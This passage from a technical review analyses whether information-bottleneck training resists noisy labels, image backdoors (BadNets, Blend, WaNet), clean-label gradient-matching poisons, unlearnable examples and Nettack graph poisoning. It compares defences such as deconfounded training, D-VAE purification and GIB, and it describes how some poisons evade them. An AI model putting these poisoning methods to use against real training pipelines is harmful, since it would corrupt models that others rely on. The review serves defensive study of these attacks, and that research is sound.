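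They therefore drop I(X;Z) from the objective and compress the network's features directly, in two ways. One is ordinary dropout, applied to whole feature channels. The other, Nested Dropout, keeps the first k channels and switches off the rest, with k redrawn each time and small values more likely. Early channels are kept most often, so the network learns to put the most useful information there. On CIFAR-10 the channels ended up ordered by how much information they carried about the label. At test time, the method keeps the number of channels that works best on a validation set.

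Each random mask turns the network into a slightly different model. Chen and colleagues prove that the training loss splits into a term for how far the average model is from the noisy labels and a term for how much the individual models differ from that average. An ordinary network has no second term, so training can only push it closer to the labels. With random masks, the loss also rewards patterns that many of the models share. A memorised mistake is less likely to be one of these patterns, so masking should help.

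In a second stage, two such networks train each other by Co-teaching. Each network picks the examples on which it has the smallest loss, which are likely to have correct labels, and passes them to the other to train on. The complete method reached 75.0% accuracy on Clothing1M, a million shop photographs with many wrong labels, about the same as the best methods of the time. On Animal-10N it reached 84.5%, compared with 83.4% for the previous best. These scores reflect Co-teaching's selection of examples as well as compression. The method also needs a held-out set of clean labels to tune the amount of compression, which many people with noisy data don't have.

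### Does a bottleneck refuse to learn random labels?

If every training label is random, a model that learns nothing is behaving correctly. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, treats this as a minimum test of sound generalisation and reports that his bottleneck models pass it. His objective is the form of IB, mentioned earlier, that penalises only the information about the input that the label does not account for:

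$$-\gamma\, I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y)$$

Here β = 1/(1 + γ), so Fischer's usual reference point of γ = 1 corresponds to β = 0.5. Ideally, the model satisfies I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z), so it keeps all the information in the input that is relevant to the label and nothing else. Fischer calls this the minimum necessary information.

For random labels, this ideal depends on the distribution it refers to, as the theory of noisy labels did. The ideal model stores nothing when the supply of images is endless, but on a fixed training set it stores every label, right or wrong. Fischer notes that common image datasets give each distinct image a single label.

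So the objective on the training set does not explain why his models fail to memorise. More likely, the noisy encoder and the penalty keep gradient descent from starting to learn signals that differ from image to image. The collapse at 50% symmetric noise may have had the same cause. A VIB model stuck at 10% accuracy would pass the random-label test perfectly, so a good result on that test is informative only if the model is also accurate when only some of the training labels are wrong.

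### LIMIT: training without direct access to the labels

Harutyunyan and colleagues designed LIMIT to restrict I(W;Y|X), the label information in the weights. It trains the classifier on gradients that an auxiliary network predicts from the image alone.

The classifier outputs a raw score for each class, together written a, and the softmax function s turns these scores into probabilities. The usual cross-entropy gradient with respect to the scores is s(a) − y, where y has a one for the training label and zeros elsewhere. This is the only place where the label appears. LIMIT substitutes

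$$\mu = s(a) - s(r(x))$$

where r is the auxiliary network. The classifier updates all its weights from μ, and the auxiliary network learns to make μ match the true gradient.

The difference between the two gradients is s(r(x)) − y, so the auxiliary network is effectively a classifier trained on the noisy labels, and the main classifier trains on its answers. LIMIT therefore closely resembles knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another, and it works only as long as the auxiliary network doesn't memorise the noisy labels. A penalty on the length of μ limits memorisation by keeping the auxiliary network's answers close to the main classifier's, and Harutyunyan and colleagues found this penalty essential. The version that did better on handwritten digits also limits memorisation by fitting the gradients with absolute error, which is less sensitive to wrong labels than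 squared error.

They also prove a limit on the label information in each update when the predicted gradient contains Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If μ has d coordinates and an average squared length of at most L², the limit is

$$\frac{d}{2}\log_2\!\Big(1 + \frac{L^2}{d\,\sigma^2}\Big)$$

The limit is 0.76 bits per example per pass for ten classes, σ = 0.3 and L² = 0.1. Over the 400 passes allowed, the total could reach about 300 bits per example, while memorising a label at 80% noise takes at most 3.3 bits. Training was also faster and worked just as well without the added noise, so the researchers dropped it, which makes the limit infinite. The theorem that low label information forces training errors is sound, but nothing guarantees that a network trained with LIMIT has low label information.

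On handwritten digits with 80% of the labels wrong, ordinary training reached 87.2% accuracy on clean test images, while LIMIT reached 97.7%. LIMIT's training accuracy stayed near 20%, the share of correct labels. Training with absolute error alone reached 93.2%, so a robust loss accounts for part of the gain. Adding Gaussian noise to the ordinary gradients gave 85.3%, slightly worse than ordinary training.

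A softer version was much less effective, reaching 89.3%. It kept the true gradients and penalised the classifier only when the auxiliary network could not predict them. This penalty can influence the classifier only through the size of the activations in its last hidden layer, which is too weak an effect to stop memorisation.

On larger datasets, LIMIT needed a better starting point for its auxiliary network. The table compares LIMIT with ordinary training and with DMI, a loss based on the determinant of the matrix of predicted against given labels. The last column shows results for LIMIT when its auxiliary network starts from the best ordinarily trained model.

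| Training labels | Ordinary training | DMI | LIMIT | LIMIT, pre-trained start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 85.2% | 88.3% | 91.5% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | 69.0% | 72.5% | 75.7% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | 38.8% | 38.9% | 35.8% | 44.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric (four classes) | 81.8% | 89.6% | 84.2% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | 44.9% | 46.1% | 49.5% | 60.8% |

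These scores are for the absolute-error version. On Clothing1M, the squared-error version with a pre-trained start reached 71.4%, compared with 68.9% for ordinary training and 71.2% for DMI. The difference from DMI is within the error margin of about 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues reached 75.0% two years later with a different set-up, but LIMIT's scores are clearly out of date by now. Each CIFAR-10 score comes from a single run.

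LIMIT can also help find mislabelled examples, because a label is probably wrong when the gradient predicted by the auxiliary network is far from the true gradient. In Harutyunyan and colleagues' tests with symmetric noise, more than 99% of the time, a randomly chosen mislabelled example had a larger gap between the two gradients than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. With 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the figure was 91.1%. Mistakes that follow a pattern are harder to detect because the auxiliary network partly learns the pattern.

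### How to tell whether a model has memorised

Experiments on label noise usually check for memorisation by counting how many wrong training labels a model reproduces, but this count can miss memorisation entirely. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) gives a counterexample with three or more classes. Suppose a model answers correctly for every correctly labelled image, but for each mislabelled one it gives a different wrong class, chosen by a fixed rule. It might call a dog "truck" whenever the training label is "cat", and "frog" whenever the label is "truck". The model never reproduces a wrong label, yet anyone who knows the true classes can work out every wrong label from its answers.

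Gradient descent is unlikely to produce such a model, but a milder version seems possible, in which memorised mistakes affect a network's predictions without fully determining them. LIMIT's 20% training accuracy is therefore good evidence against memorisation, but not proof. The 2026 paper instead shuffles the noisy labels among images of the same true class and checks whether the model's predictions are more closely related to the real assignment than to the shuffled ones. If they are, the weights must contain information about the particular mistakes in the training set. The test needs the true labels, which researchers always have when they simulate the noise.

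## Experiments: backdoors and other poisons in images

The theory predicts that a penalty on I(X;Z) won't remove a backdoor, because following the trigger takes no extra bits. Experiments on images support this only indirectly. One defence with an IB term stops most backdoors, but other parts of the defence are probably responsible, and it fails against subtler poisons with correct labels. Compression works most clearly against availability poisons, when the defender compresses the images before training and ignores the labels.

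### Measuring information in a network

*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* tracks how much information a network keeps about its input while it learns from backdoored images. This is hard to measure because an ordinary network is deterministic and almost never produces exactly the same activations for two different images. The activations therefore identify the image. Over a training set of 50,000 images, the mutual information I(X;Z) between image and activations is log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits, both before and after training, with or without a backdoor.

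Earlier studies got values that changed during training by rounding the activations into bins. The result depends on bin width, because coarse bins merge many images and fine bins separate them all. A curve may fall during training only because the activations have moved relative to the bins.

The paper avoids this by adding Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.4, to the activations throughout the network during both training and measurement. If two images' activations differ by less than the noise, the later layers can't distinguish them, and I(X;Z) has a meaningful finite value. The noise plays the same role as in a VIB, but the training has no compression penalty. With some changes to the architecture, test accuracy stayed above 90%.

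Nobody can calculate I(X;Z) exactly for photographs, so the paper estimates it with InfoNCE. A small separate network receives a set of activations and several images, and learns to pick the image that produced the activations. The better it does, the more the activations reveal about the image. The estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the number of images to choose from. With 512 wrong images and one right one, the limit is about 9 bits, while telling apart all 5,000 images in a CIFAR-10 class would take 12.3. The estimate would not show differences above the limit.

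On artificial Gaussian data whose true mutual information was about 2.9 nats, InfoNCE was steadier and more accurate than MINE, another common estimator. It also estimated the information that a trigger's presence gives about the label at 0.1929 nats, close to the exact value of 0.1936. Both quantities are small, so these good results don't show how accurate the estimates are when the representation holds many bits about each image.

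### What triggered images leave in the representation

The main experiments used an 18-layer network (ResNet-18) trained on CIFAR-10. For most attacks, 10% of the images in every class were given a trigger and labelled as class 0 (airplanes). The paper measured I(X;Z) separately for each class, and for the clean and triggered images within class 0. All images in such a group have the same training label, so the measurement includes only the information that the representation keeps beyond the label.

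BadNets uses a visible patch as its trigger, Blend lays a faint pattern over the whole image, and WaNet warps the image slightly. The label-consistent attack is a clean-label attack that distorts airplane images with an adversarial perturbation and adds small marks in the corners.

For BadNets, the network kept more information about triggered images than about clean ones, and the gap lasted until the end of training. For Blend, the information about triggered images fell almost to zero. For WaNet, it ended between the levels for BadNets and Blend, and for the label-consistent attack it ended below the level for clean images. With only 1% of the images poisoned, it quickly fell to near zero for Blend and WaNet.

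The extra bits in the BadNets result must describe the picture outside the patch, because the patch is the same on every triggered image and can't contribute any information within that group. Triggered images come from all ten classes, whereas clean images in class 0 all show airplanes, so a network that still represents the original class of a triggered image could hold up to 3.3 bits more about it. The paper gives a similar explanation, that the network stores the trigger and the original content side by side. Its plots of the representation show the triggered images forming one cluster early in training and splitting into smaller clusters later.

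The paper also concludes that the crude BadNets patch is among the stealthiest attacks from the network's point of view. It bases this on a score that averages how far class 0 differs from the other classes at several points in training. A low score means that the poisoned class looks normal. One half of the score uses I(X;Z), and the other uses the information that Z holds about the network's own output, because information about a constant label is always zero. For CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning (25% of class 0 for the label-consistent attack), the scores were:

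| Attack | Difference in I(X;Z) | Difference in information about the output | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.390 | 0.174 | 0.282 |
| WaNet | 0.326 | 0.473 | 0.400 |
| Blend | 0.392 | 0.496 | 0.444 |
| Adap-Blend (a subtler Blend) | 0.533 | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Label-consistent | 0.593 | 0.463 | 0.528 |
| FTrojan (changes image frequencies) | 0.416 | 0.683 | 0.550 |

BadNets looks the most normal overall only because of the column on the network's output. On I(X;Z) alone, WaNet looks more normal than BadNets, and Blend is level with BadNets. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, BadNets has the largest difference in I(X;Z) of the four attacks tested. The label-consistent attack has a lower average score than BadNets on SVHN, and also on CIFAR-10 at the lower poisoning rate.

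The measure behind the output column is also doubtful, because low information about the output can mean complete confidence, while the paper treats high information as the sign of confidence. If a network gives every triggered image the same near-certain answer, its output hardly varies, so Z can carry almost no information about it. The finding that BadNets blends in best is too weakly supported to rely on.

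### What a penalty would change

These networks were trained without a penalty on I(X;Z), but the measurements suggest what a penalty would do. With Blend, the network already keeps almost no information about a triggered image except that it has the trigger. In the plots, these images form a small cluster separate from the genuine airplanes. Under 10% poisoning, about 53% of the images labelled "airplane" carry the trigger, so keeping the two clusters apart takes about 1 bit for each image with that label, or 0.19 bits averaged over the whole dataset. A penalty would favour merging the clusters, as the theory predicts, but this would not remove the backdoor.

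With BadNets, the network also keeps the original content of the triggered images, so there is more to compress. A compression penalty would favour discarding that content, which would make the triggered images look more like those in the Blend attack.

Triggered images have unusual I(X;Z) values, but these would be hard to use to detect poisoning. The values are above normal for BadNets and below normal for Blend, and at 1% poisoning the value for class 0 as a whole is almost the same as for other classes. The researchers separated the triggered images from the clean ones using their knowledge of which images they had poisoned.

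### Deconfounded training

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning*, combine an IB objective with a second network that they deliberately let the attacker corrupt. They view a backdoor as a confounder, a hidden common cause that affects both the image and its label. The attacker adds a patch to the image and changes its label, so the patch and the label become associated regardless of what the picture shows.

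The corrupted network trains on the poisoned data for only about five passes, because networks learn a simple trigger much faster than they learn real classes. By then its loss on triggered images is close to zero, while its loss on clean images is still falling. Its weights are then frozen. Let R be its representation of an image and Z the representation in a new network, which is the one the defender will use. The new network minimises

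$$-I(Y;Z) + \beta\, I(X;Z) + I(Z;R)$$

The first two terms are the ordinary IB objective. The third rewards the new network for making its representation of images independent of the corrupted network's.

In practice, each term becomes something simpler:

- **Prediction.** The new network trains on cross-entropy with a weight for each image. The weight is the corrupted network's loss on the image divided by the sum of both networks' losses. If the corrupted network has a loss of 0.01 on a triggered image and the new network has a loss of 2.3, the weight is 0.004. A clean image on which both have the same loss has a weight of 0.5, over a hundred times as much.
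- **Compression.** Zhang and colleagues start from VIB's KL penalty but set the encoder's noise to zero. This leaves a penalty of β times the squared length of Z.
- **Independence.** A third network, the discriminator, learns to tell whether a Z and an R came from the same image or from two different ones. The new network learns to make the two cases indistinguishable.

The compression term no longer limits information. VIB's penalty for a coordinate contains −ln σ², which goes to infinity as the noise σ goes to zero, so the bound that justified the penalty becomes infinite too. Only an ordinary penalty on large features remains, and Kirsch and colleagues pointed out that a noiseless network can shrink its activations without losing information.

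The penalty was also small. Zhang and colleagues chose β from 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001, and Z has 64 coordinates. If each coordinate is around 1 in size, the largest β gives a penalty of 0.064, compared with a cross-entropy of 2.3 for a network guessing among ten classes.

Full independence isn't possible either, because the corrupted network learns something about the real classes even in five passes. If Z and R both help predict the true class, they share information. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the independence term may therefore remove useful information, and rely on the other parts of the training to keep accuracy high.

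### How well it works, and why

The defence works very well against standard backdoors. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) isolates suspicious images and trains the network to unlearn them. Decoupling-based defence (DBD) trains the representation separately from the final classifier and begins without labels.

| Attack | Attack success, no defence | ABL | DBD | Zhang and colleagues | Their clean accuracy |
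|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 3.13% | 1.76% | 1.06% | 87.46% |
| Trojan (visible patch) | 100% | 3.88% | 3.79% | 1.24% | 87.52% |
| Blend | 100% | 14.60% | 5.12% | 1.96% | 87.48% |
| SIG (stripes, correct labels) | 99.32% | 0.36% | 0.44% | 0.25% | 87.29% |
| Dynamic (trigger varies by image) | 100% | 17.26% | 10.21% | 0.86% | 85.67% |
| WaNet | 98.55% | 22.24% | 5.86% | 4.24% | 86.55% |

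The same network reaches 89.14% when it trains on unpoisoned data without a defence, so the loss in accuracy is about two points. Average attack success was also below 2% on traffic signs and on a 12-class subset of ImageNet. With half of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, the BadNets success rate was 1.47%, though clean accuracy fell to 78.88%. Training took 11% to 17% longer than usual, whereas DBD took more than four times as long as usual.

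Zhang and colleagues report no ablation that removes one term at a time, so their results don't show how much each term contributes. The IB term seems to matter least. Its penalty is weak and doesn't limit information, and the theory gives no reason to expect even a proper IB term to remove a trigger. The weighting, by contrast, directly reduces the influence of images that the corrupted network learned early. ABL also relies on networks learning triggers early, and it cuts average attack success from 99.65% to 10.25% without a bottleneck. Setting β to zero and changing nothing else would test how much the IB term contributes, and the independence term could be tested the same way.

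WaNet was the hardest of the six attacks to defend against on CIFAR-10, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the corrupted network has more difficulty learning WaNet's subtle warping. If the corrupted network does not learn a trigger, images containing it receive normal weight when the new network is trained, and independence from R does not exclude the trigger.

They tried to exploit this weakness with an adaptive attack, which added small noise to the poisoned images so that a network would learn the trigger more slowly. Against the defence, the attack's success rate rose only to 4.31% for BadNets and 5.19% for WaNet. Their explanation is that the noise, which they had optimised on one network, stopped working when another network trained from new random weights. This attack failed to hide from the corrupted network, but a poison that carries over between networks might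 still succeed.

### Poisons with correct labels

In *Mendata*, Huang, Gong and Reiter (2023) tested gradient matching, a clean-label attack, against Zhang and colleagues' defence. The attacker slightly alters correctly labelled images so that a training step on them moves the weights in nearly the same direction as a step on the target image with the wrong label would. For a backdoor, the attacker uses images containing the trigger in place of the single target, so the trigger need not appear in the training data.

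Huang and colleagues altered 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set, all from the class the attacker wanted the model to output. No pixel value changed by more than 16 out of 255. They ran 20 trials of the targeted attack, each with a different target, and 20 of the backdoor attack.

The attacker hit the target in 17 of the 20 trials both without a defence and with Zhang and colleagues' defence. The backdoor worked on 89.5% of triggered images without the defence and 86.7% with it. The defended models classified 92.8% of clean images correctly, so they appeared normal.

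Twenty trials are too few to rule out a modest effect on the targeted attack, and Huang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method. Five of the 20 targeted attacks also succeeded against EPIC, another defence they ran, although its developers had reported no successful attacks in a similar setting. Differences in set-up might therefore explain part of the result, but probably not the difference between a success rate of about 1% and one of almost 87%.

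A likely reason is that the corrupted network has nothing to learn early from these poisons, which have no conspicuous pattern tied to a wrong label. Zhang and colleagues say that their defence becomes ineffective if the first stage doesn't capture the backdoor. SIG also leaves labels correct, but it puts the same strong stripes on every poisoned image, which makes it far easier to catch.

A deeper problem is that an IB objective depends only on the training set, while this kind of attack changes how the network classifies an image outside it. Every training label is correct, so a representation that copies the labels is both accurate and optimal on the training set. Many networks can reach the same value of the objective and still classify the target image differently. Experiments are needed to show whether a VIB's noise and penalty lead training to a network that classifies it correctly.

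### What a direct test of VIB would need

The backdoor experiments above cover the two ingredients of a VIB separately. Zhang and colleagues' network has a penalty but no noise, while the network in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* has noise but no penalty. Neither experiment shows what happens when a plain VIB is trained on poisoned images, so neither can directly confirm or refute the theory.

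A direct test would train one network on the same poisoned images at β = 0 and at several larger values, raising β gradually to avoid the collapse that VIB suffered with noisy labels. It would report clean accuracy alongside each attack success rate.

The theory predicts that BadNets should succeed at every β that allows an accurate model, unless the trigger is so faint or rare that gradient descent fails to find it. When 10% of ten-class data carries the trigger, a flag for triggered images takes 3.32 bits about the input and gives 2.40 bits about the label, so representing the trigger is worthwhile at any β below 0.72. With 1% poisoning, the threshold is 0.48. In the VIB experiments on ImageNet and noisy labels, β was 0.01, far below both thresholds. If attack success fell steadily as β rose while accuracy held up, the theory would be missing something about how real networks train.

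There is no such prediction for gradient matching, so that half of the test is more informative. A bottleneck could discard the small alterations, or it could rely on the same features as an ordinary network and misclassify the same targets.

### Compressing the images before training

A different kind of compression has done much better against availability poisons. The poisons in these experiments are "unlearnable examples". Someone changes every training image slightly, usually by at most 8 out of 255 per pixel value, and leaves the labels correct. A network trained on these images does little better than guessing on ordinary ones. People can poison their own photographs this way to protect them from companies that collect training data without permission, so the "defender" against the poison may be the company.

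*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) explains how these attacks work. The poison adds a faint pattern that depends on the class, and the network learns the pattern instead of the content. Artificial patterns also work if a simple linear rule can use them to separate the classes. The network performs poorly on test images because they lack the pattern and it has learned little else.

Such a pattern is nearly ideal for an IB objective because it identifies the class and almost nothing else. Compression that takes the label into account should therefore preserve the poison.

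Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, compress without the label. A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes an image as a noisy representation z, as VIB does, but its decoder tries to rebuild the image x instead of predicting the label. Their version minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \max\big(\mathrm{KL}[p(z|x)\,\|\,r(z)],\ k\big)$$

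where x̂ is the rebuilt image, λ is a weight and k is a target for the KL divergence. The penalty stops falling once the divergence reaches k, so k sets how much information z can hold. A classifier then trains on the rebuilt images.

The autoencoder tends to keep a detail if dropping it would add a lot of pixel error, and dropping the poison adds little. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures image error in decibels, with higher values for closer copies. A poison that changes every pixel value by 8/255 gives a PSNR of about 30. With Yu and colleagues' final settings, the autoencoder's copies of CIFAR images had a PSNR of about 28, which corresponds to 1.6 times the poison's squared error. The autoencoder can therefore drop the poison completely and still rebuild the images that closely.

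They also give an argument specific to the KL penalty. Suppose a feature clusters around two values, one per class, that are 2δ apart, with a spread of s within each class. The poison is strongest when r = δ/s is large, because the classes then barely overlap. Once the feature is scaled to mean zero and variance one, its divergence from the standard Gaussian prior is between ½ ln(1 + r²) − ln 2 and ½ ln(1 + r²). At r = 10, the divergence is between 1.6 and 2.3 nats. Capping the divergence therefore limits r, which makes the feature less predictive. VIB uses the same prior, but its prediction term favours a large r, which the autoencoder's objective doesn't do directly.

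On poisoned CIFAR-10, test accuracy first rose as Yu and colleagues tightened the cap and the poison disappeared, then fell as the compression began to destroy the images. At the same PSNR, the autoencoder's images gave higher accuracy than JPEG-compressed images.

A plain autoencoder doesn't remove every poison, so their full method, D-VAE, works in two stages:

1. **Estimating the poison.** A tight cap produces blurred images with most of the poison missing, so the difference between the original and the rebuilt image contains it. An extra decoder learns to predict that difference from z and a learned vector for each class. The method subtracts the prediction from the original image.
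2. **Rebuilding the image.** A second autoencoder with a looser cap repeats the subtraction on the improved images and then rebuilds them. The rebuilt images become the training set.

The first stage works because most of these poisons vary little within a class, so a short description can capture them. To check that this stage had found the poison, Yu and colleagues added the estimated patterns to clean images. Networks trained on those images classified between 9.6% and 28.6% of clean test images correctly, depending on the poison.

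The table compares defences on CIFAR-10. Greyscale, JPEG and bit-depth reduction, which allows fewer shades per colour, come from image shortcut squeezing, a 2023 method by Liu and colleagues. Adversarial training trains the network on deliberately altered images. AVATAR cleans images with a generative model trained on unpoisoned CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Accuracy, unpoisoned training data | Average accuracy over eight poisons |
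|---|---|---|
| None | 94.57% | 15.69% |
| Greyscale | 92.74% | 38.29% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 88.95% | 52.80% |
| Adversarial training | 85.17% | 74.68% |
| JPEG | 85.47% | 82.64% |
| AVATAR | 89.61% | 84.67% |
| D-VAE | 93.29% | 90.01% |

After JPEG compression, accuracy on poisoned data is within three points of accuracy on clean data compressed the same way, so JPEG removes nearly all of the poison's effect. But it also damages the pictures, which lowers accuracy by nine points even without poison. D-VAE mostly avoids this damage. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it raised average accuracy from 4.67% to 75.00%.

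The method works less well on poisons that take up a lot of the image or change a few pixels drastically. One attack adds smooth coloured blocks, and another sets a single pixel to its maximum value. Both patterns are easy to preserve when rebuilding an image. Without the first stage, accuracy was 66.76% for the blocks and 51.71% for the single pixel, against more than 90% for several of the fainter poisons. The subtraction step raised accuracy to 91.20% for the blocks and 88.95% for the single pixel, so compression alone was not enough here, and the method had to learn what the poison looked like for each class.

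### Compression against backdoor triggers

By the same reasoning, input compression should remove faint triggers but keep a visible patch, because a patch of solid colour takes few bits to store and omitting it would cause a large error. According to *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026), earlier invisible triggers fail when images are lossily compressed, but an attack designed with compression in mind keeps working.

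Gradient matching also depends on small changes to pixels, which random noise can obscure. As a crude baseline, Huang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to all the training images except a small reference set that they treated as mostly clean. With the noise set to keep accuracy between about 90% and 91%, the targeted attack succeeded in one to five of 20 trials, down from 17, and backdoor success fell from 89.5% to between 32% and 42%.

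Some runs used more noise and a reference set of 500 images per class, which a filter had picked from the poisoned data. In these runs, no targeted attack succeeded and the backdoor worked on 4.2% of triggered images. Accuracy was 86.5%, about five points below that of the undefended models. Random noise limits what a network can learn from small details of an image, whether or not those details predict the label, and it worked far better against these poisons than Zhang and colleagues' defence.

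## Experiments: targeted poisoning of graphs

A bottleneck is more likely to help against a poisoned graph than against a backdoored set of images. The attacker usually adds false links without changing the labels. These links don't help predict the labels, so the objective doesn't reward a model for keeping them. In the first tests, the graph information bottleneck (GIB) from the noisy-label experiments resisted a targeted attack much better than ordinary graph networks on two of three datasets. A later test found smaller gains, and nobody appears to have tested GIB against an attacker who knows how it works.

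### How an attacker poisons a graph

The experiments use Cora and two similar citation networks, in which each node is a research paper and each edge is a citation. To predict a paper's topic, a graph neural network repeatedly combines the paper's representation with those of its neighbours. A graph convolutional network (GCN) roughly averages them, while a graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

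Combining information from neighbours helps a graph neural network because papers mostly cite others on the same topic, but it also lets an attacker mislead the network by adding false links. If a paper on neural networks has one real citation and an attacker adds three links to genetics papers, three quarters of what the network receives from the neighbours is about genetics. According to *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026), attacks that change edges work better than attacks that change features.

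In the poisoning version, the attacker changes the edges before training. The false edges can distort what the model learns, and they are still there when the model classifies the target. In the test-time version, the attacker changes the edges only after training, as with adversarial examples.

### Compressing the choice of neighbours

In *Graph Information Bottleneck*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2020) minimise −I(Y;Z) + βI(D;Z), where D contains the words of the papers in a citation graph and the citations between them. VIB's derivation assumes independent examples, but linked papers are related and there is only one graph. Wu, Ren and colleagues therefore assume that a paper depends on the rest of the graph only through the papers within a few links of it.

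Their network is a modified GAT. For each paper, one layer does the following:

1. It scores the papers within one or two links.
2. It turns the scores into probabilities and draws a random set of neighbours. One version, GIB-Cat, draws two or three at each distance. The other, GIB-Bern, decides on each neighbour separately, like a weighted coin toss.
3. It adds up the representations of the chosen neighbours, converts the sum into the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian, and draws the paper's new representation from it, as VIB does.

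Two penalties replace the single KL term. One limits the information in the new representation, using a learned mixture of 100 Gaussians as the prior. The other limits the information in the choice of neighbours by penalising selection probabilities that differ from equal chances (GIB-Cat) or from 0.5 (GIB-Bern). The penalties had weights of 0.001 and 0.01. Both were set to zero for the first quarter of training and rose gradually over the second quarter, similar to the gradual increase in β that helped VIB start learning from noisy labels.

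### The Nettack results

Wu, Ren and colleagues tested the models with Nettack, a published attack that uses a simplified graph network to choose the most damaging changes around a target. They allowed one to four changes per target, each adding or removing a citation or altering a word. Over 99% of the changes were to citations. Most of these were additions, nearly all of which linked papers on different topics.

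Each dataset had 40 targets: ten that a model classified with high confidence, ten that it barely classified correctly and twenty chosen at random. The comparison included two purpose-built defences. GCNJaccard deletes citations between papers with too few words in common. RGCN represents papers as Gaussians and gives less weight to uncertain ones. The table shows the percentage of targets classified correctly, and the last two columns are averages over one to four changes.

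| Dataset | Model | Poisoning, 1 change | 2 | 3 | 4 | Poisoning average | Test-time average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GAT | 50.5 | 38.0 | 33.5 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| | GCNJaccard | 47.0 | 38.0 | 33.5 | 28.5 | 36.8 | 36.6 |
| | RGCN | 46.5 | 35.5 | 29.0 | 25.5 | 34.1 | 35.4 |
| | GIB-Cat | 60.0 | 50.0 | 39.5 | 30.0 | 44.9 | 49.1 |
| Pubmed | GAT | 39.5 | 31.0 | 30.0 | 25.5 | 31.5 | 34.0 |
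| | GCNJaccard | 36.0 | 32.5 | 31.0 | 28.5 | 32.0 | 32.3 |
| | RGCN | 38.5 | 31.5 | 29.5 | 27.0 | 31.6 | 33.5 |
| | GIB-Cat | 71.0 | 48.0 | 37.5 | 28.5 | 46.3 | 48.0 |
| Citeseer | GAT | 38.0 | 23.5 | 16.5 | 12.0 | 22.5 | 30.5 |
| | GCNJaccard | 42.5 | 30.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 26.1 | 26.8 |
| | RGCN | 31.0 | 19.5 | 13.5 | 5.0 | 17.3 | 24.4 |
| | GIB-Cat | 30.0 | 14.0 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 15.0 | 37.1 |

Wu, Ren and colleagues report that, averaged over poisoning and test-time changes, GIB-Cat beats GCNJaccard by 10.3 points and RGCN by 12.3 on Cora, and both by about 15 on Pubmed. Under poisoning alone, its lead on Cora is 8.1 points over GCNJaccard and 10.8 over RGCN, and its lead on Pubmed is still more than 14 points over both. GIB-Bern scores about the same as GIB-Cat on both datasets.

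The lead shrinks quickly as the attacker makes more changes. On poisoned Pubmed, GIB-Cat is 35 points ahead of GCNJaccard after one change and level with it after four. By then every model scores below 33%, the rate expected from guessing among Pubmed's three topics. The attack doesn't explain all of the Pubmed lead, because GIB-Cat was already 6.5 points ahead of GAT on the untouched graph. The two defences are also weak baselines, since on Cora and Pubmed neither was much better than an undefended GCN, which averaged 35.9% and 32.0% respectively under poisoning.

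### The loss on Citeseer

On poisoned Citeseer, GIB-Cat scores 11 points lower than GCNJaccard on average. Wu, Ren and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's many papers with few links. Half of the Citeseer targets have a single citation link, compared with 21.5% on Cora. The best attack on such a paper is to link it to a paper on another topic with very different words, and GCNJaccard deletes exactly those links.

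This explains why GCNJaccard does well, but not why GIB-Cat also falls 7.5 points below plain GAT. Sparse links can't be the whole reason, since GIB-Cat clearly leads on the same dataset when the changes come after training. GIB-Cat's average drops by 22 points between the two settings, while GCN's drops by about 6 and GAT's by 8.

On Cora and Pubmed, GCN's average accuracy differs by at most two points between the two settings. The false links there seem to do harm mostly when the model classifies the target, and training on them adds little. That makes the attack similar to an adversarial example, and there was already some evidence that bottlenecks help against those. Citeseer is the only one of the three datasets where training on the poisoned graph clearly does extra damage to the undefended networks, and GIB fails there. The evidence is limited to one dataset and 40 targets, but it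 weakens the claim that GIB protects the training itself.

### Most of the gain comes from the edges

To separate the two kinds of compression, Wu, Ren and colleagues trained versions of the model on Cora with only one of them. Under poisoning, the results were:

| Model | 1 change | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT (no compression) | 50.5 | 38.0 | 33.5 | 26.0 | 37.0 |
| Features only | 54.5 | 41.0 | 36.0 | 31.0 | 40.6 |
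| Choice of neighbours only (GIB-Cat's sampling) | 60.5 | 47.5 | 36.0 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Both (GIB-Cat) | 60.0 | 50.0 | 39.5 | 30.0 | 44.9 |

Compressing only the features, the version closest to an ordinary VIB, adds 3.6 points to GAT's average accuracy. Its accuracy falls from 54.5% to 31.0% as the number of changes rises from one to four. Compressing only the choice of neighbours adds 6.9 points, compared with 7.9 for the full model. The attacker works almost entirely by adding false citations, so the model probably gains by ignoring suspicious edges. At four changes, all the compressed versions are within 1.5 points of one another, which is less than the spread between runs.

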